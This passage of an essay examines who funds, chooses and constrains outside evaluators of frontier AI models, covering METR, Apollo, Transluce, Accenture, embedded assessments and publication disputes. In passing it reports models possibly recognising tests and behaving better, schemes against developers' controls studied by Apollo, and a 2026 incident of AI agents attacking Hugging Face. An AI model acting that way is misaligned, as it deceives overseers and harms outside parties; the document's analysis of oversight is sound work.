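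Lawsuits can also force out of business vendors that would otherwise have stayed in the market. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, went bankrupt in 1990 with more than a hundred suits against it. Losing a careless firm may be good for the people who rely on audits, but each firm is harder to punish when there are fewer of them, as KPMG's treatment suggests.

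Vendors that stay may protect themselves by overstating risks. Valentin Dimitrov, Darius Palia and Leo Tang compared corporate bond ratings before and after Dodd–Frank and found that the ratings became stricter but no more informative. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, and bond prices reacted less to downgrades. A safety tester could likewise list every conceivable hazard, which would bury the serious ones but let it say that it had warned the client.

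There is less direct evidence that liability makes vendors narrow their scope, but a vendor that is liable for missing anything it agreed to examine has a clear incentive to agree to examine less. The conditions on the Brumadinho certificate had a similar effect because they excluded a danger that the dam might face.

More refusals don't always mean that engineers are being too cautious. In the spring of 2019, more than 50 Brazilian mining dams failed to obtain a new declaration of stability, and the regulator stopped them from taking more waste. Engineers had just seen colleagues arrested, and the government had tightened its rules, so we can't tell from the figure how much was due to fear and how much to better standards. But some of those dams had passed only months earlier, and a refusal was more useful to the people living below them than another doubtful pass.

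## AI evaluation: who funds and chooses the evaluators

The two firms that refused to certify the Brumadinho dam lost a paying client. Some AI evaluators don't face this risk because donors or taxpayers pay for their work. But they still need the developer's permission to examine a model before its release, and the developer usually decides which evaluators to invite.

AI developers have few specialised private evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples. Several concentrate on one kind of risk, as SecureBio does on biological threats. A developer may therefore struggle to find a more lenient evaluator with the same skills, but where evaluation is voluntary, it can choose not to have an outside evaluation at all.

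### Where evaluators get their money

METR is funded mainly by donations. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it lists supporters such as the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and people from the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute also gives it money, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Why donate?* argues that a wide range of donors keeps its evaluations independent. That makes sense, since no single donor can then threaten the whole budget.

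METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it used to be less strict. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that policy, nearly half of METR's funding could have come from people whose salaries and shares depended on the companies it evaluated.

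Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for studying AI models, also raises money from donors. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models scheme against the people using them, started on charitable grants and now sells a product as well.

Other evaluators charge developers. In November 2025 OpenAI said that it offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models, though some decline payment because of their own policies. It pays in cash or by covering the cost of using its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. An evaluator can still hope that OpenAI will invite it back. Google has also paid outside groups for their time, including those that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

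Commercial evaluators must also satisfy investors. Irregular, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors led by Sequoia and Redpoint. Sequoia had also invested in OpenAI, one of Irregular's clients. Gray Swan sells software that protects AI systems and runs competitions in which outsiders try to break models' safeguards. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee.

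The British government funds the AI Security Institute, at about £66 million a year as of 2025. It doesn't need developers' money, but ministers can change what it looks for. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

| Source of support | Examples | Who could withdraw it after an unwelcome finding |
|---|---|---|
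| Donations | METR, Transluce | Donors |
| Fees for testing | Irregular, Gray Swan | The developer |
| Government budget | AI Security Institute | Ministers |
| Sales of other products | Apollo, Gray Swan | Customers, who may include developers |
| Free model access and credits | METR | The developer |

The last row matters even to an evaluator that takes no money from developers. METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, because several developers let METR use their models for free even when it isn't evaluating them. Companies already gave METR free computing credits during its earliest work, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*.

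If a developer cut off METR's free tokens, METR could use donors' money to buy access to the developer's public models, but not to its unreleased models or internal records. Donors have much less reason to support an evaluator that loses access to those models and records.

### Who did the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, matches every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Other organisations did the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

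The same few outside evaluators appeared in different developers' cards, and some had received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supported much of this work. The researchers found the funding significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This is weak evidence of unusual concentration, because funders choose causes deliberately and any small, specialised field would probably show the same result.

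The researchers could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. A developer may leave an evaluator's name out of a system card, and an evaluator may keep its clients private, so both outside testing and developers' payments for it could be more common than the paper shows. Counting evaluations also gives a quick automated test the same weight as weeks of work by specialists.

The 68% figure shows that most of the evaluations in the cards came from employees of the company that wanted to release the model. An outside evaluator that depends on the developer for a fifth of its income also has a conflict of interest, but a smaller one.

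### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, documents and employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the evaluators will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

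Anthropic and Accenture were already close business partners. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's Claude models. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "our largest ever deployment". The companies also develop products together, including a cybersecurity platform called Cyber.AI, which Accenture advertises on its website.

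Accenture uses Claude and sells services built on it, so under the ISO/IEC definitions its evaluation looks more like a second-party assessment than a third-party one.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the company knows how businesses use AI in practice. Faculty, an Accenture business, will lead the work. It had worked on AI safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic before Accenture announced plans to buy it, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026).

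Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluator's work directly but says the money should come from pooled or government sources, which do not yet exist.

Accenture's reasons appear to be largely commercial. It sells AI to companies that worry about the technology's safety, so it stands to gain from an evaluation that reassures them and from being known as a firm that can do one. Investors seemed to like the deal, as Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading (Reuters, *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation*, 2026).

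The fee probably gives Anthropic little leverage. Even if its whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's 2025 revenue of about $70 billion. Accenture also has other AI suppliers. It struck a similar deal with OpenAI a week before its Anthropic deal, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). By DeAngelo's argument about firm size, Accenture has far more to lose from a scandal than from annoying a client.

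An adverse finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales even if Anthropic took the criticism well, and a promise to keep Accenture on as evaluator would not remove that risk. But Accenture also has a good reason to look for flaws, because its customers will blame it if a system it installed goes wrong. It benefits from finding serious flaws and having Anthropic fix them quietly. The partnership may therefore harm Accenture's public reporting more than its search for flaws.

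A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If two evaluators examine the same part of the company, it is riskier for the first to overlook something.

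In the same update, Anthropic said that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the first condition, and its free tokens raise only a modest question about the second. Accenture is a harder case because it has a business group built around Claude and thousands of programmers who use Anthropic's tool every day.

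### A benchmark, a takeover and a monitoring tool

A developer can also pay for the test itself. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, developed with professional mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

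Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role earlier, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some problems back as a check. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers of the announcement had reason to want to know that the company reporting the score had seen problems from the test.

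Epoch's later conduct counts in its favour, because it published an unflattering result about a company that had paid it. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and reported a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, since the two sets of problems differed and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a stronger version of the model.

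Epoch now relies mainly on donors, and by far the largest is Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly named Open Philanthropy. It has given at least $34 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Epoch could probably refuse another contract like the one for FrontierMath, but it would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving.

An evaluator's owners may also hope to sell the business. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models and had assessed some of OpenAI's models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. A takeover can be worth far more to a start-up's owners than years of testing fees, so they have a strong reason not to offend a likely buyer. Conflict-of-interest rules can easily miss this incentive. NHTSA's withdrawn proposal for driverless cars would have barred assessors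 with a financial interest in the applicant, but the hope of a takeover might not have counted as one.

Apollo has a different incentive because it sells a tool that monitors AI agents as they write software. Customers have more reason to buy the tool if they believe that agents misbehave, so Apollo has a commercial reason to find failures, just as California's garages did when they could sell repairs. Apollo may also be tempted to exaggerate the failures it finds. If AI developers become major customers for the tool, Apollo will also have a reason to please them.

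### Donors and careers

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that non-profit evaluators belong to the same network as the companies they examine, even if they take no money from developers. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its giving and prioritizes AI risks.

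Bak-Coleman criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published an open letter calling for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member organisation. Hedley had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a research centre that received effective altruist money, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Another example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was a founding adviser at Transluce.

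METR's list of supporters is some evidence for the argument. It includes Longview's pooled funds and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. METR can take money from someone who may have profited greatly from Anthropic, even though it refuses gifts from a junior programmer there.

Bak-Coleman applies a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning the full details of the staff's conflicts. He thinks many would trust it less, and asks how people would feel about an environmental inspector whose charitable funders had grown rich from BP and Shell.

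The evaluators do not appear to have answered Bak-Coleman directly. METR's published policies partly answer him, since it spreads its funding among many donors and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. The field's defenders also argue that few experts understand frontier models and that most of them have worked for a developer or a group with similar funders. Financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. Bak-Coleman expects to hear that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He replies that the structure is the problem, whatever the individuals intend, because the public has to find the evaluators credible.

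His evidence establishes the connections but not their effect on any evaluation. The direction of any bias is also unclear. An investor in Anthropic would lose money if a damning report hurt the company. But many of the same donors fund this field because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and they may welcome evidence that it is dangerous. Their grants could lead evaluators to exaggerate extreme risks or neglect more ordinary harms that interest these donors less.

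Evaluators who trained together may also overlook the same problems, even if none of them is biased towards the developer. Suppose each of two evaluators finds 30% of serious flaws. Together they find 51% if their misses are unrelated, but only 30% if they find exactly the same flaws, in which case a second clean report gives the public no new information.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports let readers compare these suspicions with what an evaluator actually did. In a risk report, the developer argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR reads the argument, sees some of the unpublished evidence behind it, and publishes its opinion. The first review was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

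In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several supporting claims weak. Its main objection was that the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. METR had also noticed minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed, which suggested there could be more.

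The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in its report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, but METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Opus 4.6 was too good for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

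The survey's wording also favored a reassuring answer. One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic contacted the five employees who at first gave an answer other than "unlikely" to discuss it, but did not question those who had answered "unlikely". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

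Anthropic then reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question. METR learned this from Anthropic's correspondence, which the company had supplied.

METR also criticised the argument's logic, because an AI system that ran every experiment while humans chose the research direction could speed up AI development dangerously without fully automating the work.

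METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

Anthropic saw METR's list of objections in March and a draft of the review in April. METR then wrote a second version to reflect corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including one to the miscounted answer. In that version, METR dropped one significant and one minor objection but still judged the evidence inadequate. METR published both versions and recommended the original, so readers could see what the client's changes had removed.

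### What the reviews can prove

The reviews show that METR was willing to say publicly that a developer's safety argument was not good enough. They also give some evidence about whether a developer will keep working with a critical reviewer. Six months after the harsher review, Anthropic gave METR's staff much deeper access, which led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The criticism did not end the relationship and may have strengthened it, because praise is worth more to a client when the reviewer has found fault before.

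Both of these 2026 METR reviews accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, so they did not test how the company responds to more serious disagreement. Each also appeared after the model's release, when an objection could embarrass Anthropic but not delay the launch. Nobody knows how Anthropic would treat an evaluator that called a finished model too dangerous to sell weeks before its planned release.

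Outsiders also can't tell what METR missed in its reviews, though they can judge the objections it raised. No other team has repeated the reviews with the same documents, whereas researchers in Gujarat could take a second sample from the same chimney. METR also depended on Anthropic for some of its evidence, and a less candid company might not have mentioned the employee who never answered the question.

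One developer's tolerance of criticism is a poor guide to how other developers would respond to it. A company that would punish criticism can avoid inviting critical evaluators, so outsiders see neither a harsh review nor retaliation. The evaluators with the best record of frank criticism may be the ones working for developers that can accept it.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes a new Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit of whether they comply with the law. The requirement takes effect in 2028, and developers will still choose and pay their own auditors.

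## AI evaluation: what the contract lets evaluators see and publish

An evaluator with no financial reason to please a developer can still miss a flaw if the developer gives it too little time, an old version of the model, or no access to the records that would reveal it. In the formula for a clean report, these limits reduce $d$, the chance that the evaluator finds a flaw. The developer's control over publication reduces $r$, the chance that the evaluator reports it. A developer can impose all these limits without paying for a favourable result, and it may have good reasons for each.

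### Days before release and the version supplied

Outside testers have had between a few days and several months with a model before its release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but that some had less than a week with o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests save time on known dangers but help less with dangers nobody has thought of yet.

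Short notice also makes a finding harder to act on. A developer that learns of a serious flaw two days before launch must either delay the launch or release the model anyway.

The evaluator may not get the version that the public will use. According to GPT-4's system card, the team that later became METR tested early versions and never had the final one, which could handle longer texts. For o3, by contrast, OpenAI states in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and other outside testers received both early checkpoints (copies of the model saved during development) and the final candidates for launch. Early checkpoints give evaluators more time but are less close than final candidates to what people will use.

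Testing even the final version of a model may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a developer is using a model internally, often long before release, and that others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so Apollo says testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

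### Who answers questions and who approves the text

METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with employees it had surveyed. If METR had interviewed those employees itself, it could have put the key question to the one who never answered it.

The developer may also have to approve the report. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text. This right can affect a report even if the developer never asks for a change, because the writer may leave out a sentence that the developer seems likely to dispute.

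The stated purpose of an evaluation can also narrow it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for claims about a model's safety, and to protect against blind spots. An evaluator asked to check a particular claim may do so thoroughly but never look for dangers outside it.

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of evaluators that Bak-Coleman criticised, published AEF-1, a standard setting minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to use it. If evaluators describe their working conditions against the same standard, readers can compare developers' terms. But AEF-1 is voluntary, so evaluators can't make a developer accept its conditions.

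### The pledges of September 2026

The Hugging Face attack made developers more willing to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to embedding evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on September 12 by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also joined a White House accord in which developers agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

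Anthropic said on September 18 that embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk to employees directly. This access was meant to let evaluators judge how the company worked as well as what its finished models did.

On the same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for evaluators to have the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Evaluators would have full editorial control and could speak directly to the company's board. They could have no other significant business with the developer, a condition Accenture seems to fail.

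The letter also asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators would need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, as well as funding that continued even if their conclusions were unflattering. In the incentive condition, guaranteed funding would narrow the gap between the chances of future business after a clean report ($r_0$) and after an adverse one ($r_1$), so an evaluator would lose less by reporting a failure.

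OpenAI published its own principles four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles cover four areas for testing and give the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. As with bug bounties, publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers. A delay with a firm end date doesn't change what the report contains, but people may use the model in the meantime without knowing about the flaw.

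### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control" by the developer, and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But on October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the negotiations.

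The companies worried that evaluators could take secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, they discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and stopping evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. Both restrictions could make it harder to find failures. An employee may be less candid with a colleague listening, and an evaluator who has seen how two companies handle the same danger can more easily tell when one is handling it badly. METR later reached agreements with both companies, so if either company banned evaluators from working for two developers, the ban can't have covered METR as a whole.

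Redactions are hard to settle because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Anthropic gives computing power and training methods as examples of commercially sensitive information, but they can also help an evaluator judge how capable the next model will be. The company adds that some safety information could help people misuse its models. It proposes that evaluators see this material and publish reasoned conclusions, so that the public doesn't need to see all of it.

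Publishing a conclusion without all of its supporting evidence works only if readers trust the evaluator, because they can't check the missing evidence. It's also important that a developer who can remove evidence can't remove the conclusion too.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The following table draws on descriptions from OpenAI and the evaluators. METR is studying reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing what its trainers want.

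| Evaluator | What it examines | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
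| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings made public |

Goodfire's work is the closest to consulting, because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which is generally favourable about the choice of evaluators, Mowshowitz (2026) says Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be very useful for finding flaws, but it gives outsiders less assurance than a report written for them.

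METR has more freedom. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can decide which failures to look for in it and change its experiments as it learns more. Readers could infer little about other runs from a clean result, though the largest run is a sensible place to start. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's internal monitoring. According to METR's October 2026 report on the previous assessment, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks on it.

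**Time and staff.** The terms on time and staff affect how thoroughly an evaluator can investigate. Apollo's six people will do about two person-years of work in total if they are there full-time, far more than a typical pre-release test allows. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a much shorter visit over the Christmas holidays. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These concerns are reasonable, but a broad reading of "confidentiality" could also keep out a skilled critic.

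**Models and records.** Transluce can test a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read their raw chains of thought, the text they produce while working through a problem. It can also see selected internal evaluations, many records of earlier tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything more, which again limits how thoroughly Transluce can investigate. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can partly judge what it may have missed.

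**Conversations with employees.** Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule limits the search for failures by making it difficult for a worried employee to tip off an evaluator without the company knowing.

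**Attestation.** Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour, but the rule can also suppress a true account that only OpenAI could confirm. For example, if an employee told Apollo that a team stopped running a safety test after the model failed it, and Apollo couldn't find the old results, it would need OpenAI to attest to the account before publishing it.

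Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, though not what it was. Some would assume the worst, which gives OpenAI a reason to attest to anything that isn't too damaging.

Redaction affects what evaluators report and can affect how they word it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. Transluce has editorial control over its own report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information".

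That phrase could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Under the broader wording, OpenAI could object to a damaging detail on the grounds that it isn't public, without mentioning that it is damaging. Much will depend on who wins when an evaluator thinks a confidentiality objection is a pretext.

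**Models that only OpenAI uses.** Transluce can examine at least one of these models but can't publish any results about it. The restriction doesn't limit Transluce's search, but it reduces the public's $r$ to zero for that model. This matters because Apollo argued for embedding evaluators on the grounds that serious risks can arise before a model's release. Transluce will, however, give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee may be able to act on a finding that the public never sees.

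Transluce first takes a disagreement about access or redaction to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the committee. If necessary, it can then go to the committee directly. This process can affect Transluce's search in an access dispute and its report in a redaction dispute. The committee is more independent than the employees who manage the project, but it is still part of OpenAI, which Transluce is assessing. Transluce's only other option is to say publicly that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

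OpenAI's rules also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Disclosing a conflict lets readers allow for possible bias in how an evaluator words its conclusions. A cooling-off period makes someone wait before taking a job that could create a conflict, and its effect depends on the job. Evaluators who have to wait before joining OpenAI have less reason to go easy on it as a possible employer. Making them wait before working at a rival developer protects secrets, but it could discourage skilled people from taking part, which would weaken the search for failures.

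The rules on publication include "responsible disclosure periods", which give OpenAI time to deal with a problem before an evaluator makes it public. These periods matter most when a finding is about a model that OpenAI is about to release, because a report published after the release can't help anyone decide whether to use the model at launch.

### What Anthropic has agreed to

Anthropic announced METR's access sooner, on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and that the company could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR's right to publish its results is therefore limited here too.

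METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research on November 5, three weeks after that announcement. NPR reports that the assessment raised fears that developers were getting close to AI that could build more powerful AI by itself, which led to calls for new regulation. Anthropic's power to redact evidently didn't stop METR from publishing a conclusion that was uncomfortable for the company.

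As of early December, Anthropic seems to have announced embedded agreements only with METR and Accenture. It has published less about METR's terms than Transluce has about its own, so outsiders can't compare the two developers' terms clause by clause. They don't know, for example, whether METR needs Anthropic's confirmation before it can publish what an employee says. "Employee-like" describes METR's access at Anthropic better than Transluce's at OpenAI, which Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's. But the term is imprecise, because employees at the same company can have very different access.

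### The argument over OpenAI's pledge

Several critics think OpenAI has broken its September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator could learn about a problem that nobody had thought to mention in an interview or a formal document.

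Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had warned that this might happen. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company not to use their dismissal as a reason to give outside evaluators less access. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that they believed they had never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs allowed, and that the dismissals had left colleagues unsure what was permitted. If they are right about their colleagues, even approved employees may now say less to evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

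OpenAI says it is giving evaluators deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it says it chose because they matter most for checking important safety claims. It told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Anthropic had said the same about standards in September. AEF-1 was nine months old by then, but the companies are at least partly right, since the Forum concedes in its letter that far more work is needed.

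Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible, the investigations are valuable and nobody forced OpenAI to allow them, but he concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and left out the stronger pledge of September 12.

### Why evaluators accept the terms

Transluce knows its access is limited, but it will still see information that outside evaluators generally haven't had before. It plans to return early in 2027 for a more complete assessment, with broader and deeper access. OpenAI has agreed to this in principle, though the two haven't settled the details. A short first visit lets both sides find out what works before trying something larger.

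The return visit also gives Transluce something to lose, because OpenAI could offer it less access next time if the first report is harsh. Transluce isn't taking a fee, but that future access counts towards $V$ in the incentive condition. Transluce has partly protected itself by publishing its terms and the plan to return, because people would notice if OpenAI dropped the plan after a critical report.

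Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls embedding evaluators a good first step but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings when making decisions. Apollo had worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training meant to stop models from scheming. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

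Apollo soon used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering only "one part of one model's training". Apollo had announced that it would look at training, evaluations and internal use. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation. The public can't yet tell who is right, because the dispute is partly about what the agreement means.

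A hypothetical example shows how much evaluators' access could matter. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw, equally likely to arise in any of ten parts of its development. Evaluators who can see only one part, and who find 90% of the flaws there, have a 9% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. A clean report from them lowers the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 28%. If they could see all ten parts but were half as likely to find a flaw in each, a clean report would lower the chance to about 19%.

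Apollo could therefore spend four months inside OpenAI, publish everything it found and still leave readers almost as uncertain as before. It can at least describe the limits of the assessment and warn readers not to treat a report that finds no problems as strong evidence. But it can't make OpenAI widen the assessment, and if Apollo left in protest, the public would lose whatever it might have found in the part it was allowed to see.

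## Changing who picks, pays and checks the tester

A law or a shared fund could reduce a developer's control over its evaluators by letting someone else choose them, pay them or check their work afterwards.

### Assigning the vendor

If a third party assigns the vendor, the client can't reward a clean report by hiring the vendor again. The chance of future work is then the same after a clean report ($r_0$ in the incentive condition) as after an adverse one ($r_1$).

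In the invented example with a 2% chance of exposure, a finding cost the vendor $80,000, mostly because it made renewal less likely. With assignment, a finding would be worth $40,000 to the vendor, so it would have no reason to hide a flaw. But that is still less than the $60,000 needed to justify one extra day of searching, so the vendor would do only what the contract enforced. The Gujarat researchers combined random assignment with back-checks for much the same reason.

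The United States came close to trying assignment for credit ratings in 2010, when the Senate voted to have a board choose which agency rated each new structured security. The final Dodd–Frank Act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never introduced such a system. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality. An assigner can reduce that problem by giving more work to vendors with better records, but it then needs a way to measure their quality.

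Assignment also needs several qualified vendors. If only one evaluator has the skills to test a model for biological risks, the assigner has no more choice than the developer did.

### A levy and a separate fund

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems against set criteria. The law would require AI companies to pay into a shared fund. One body would decide which IVOs qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, assign the IVOs and pay them. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the fund.

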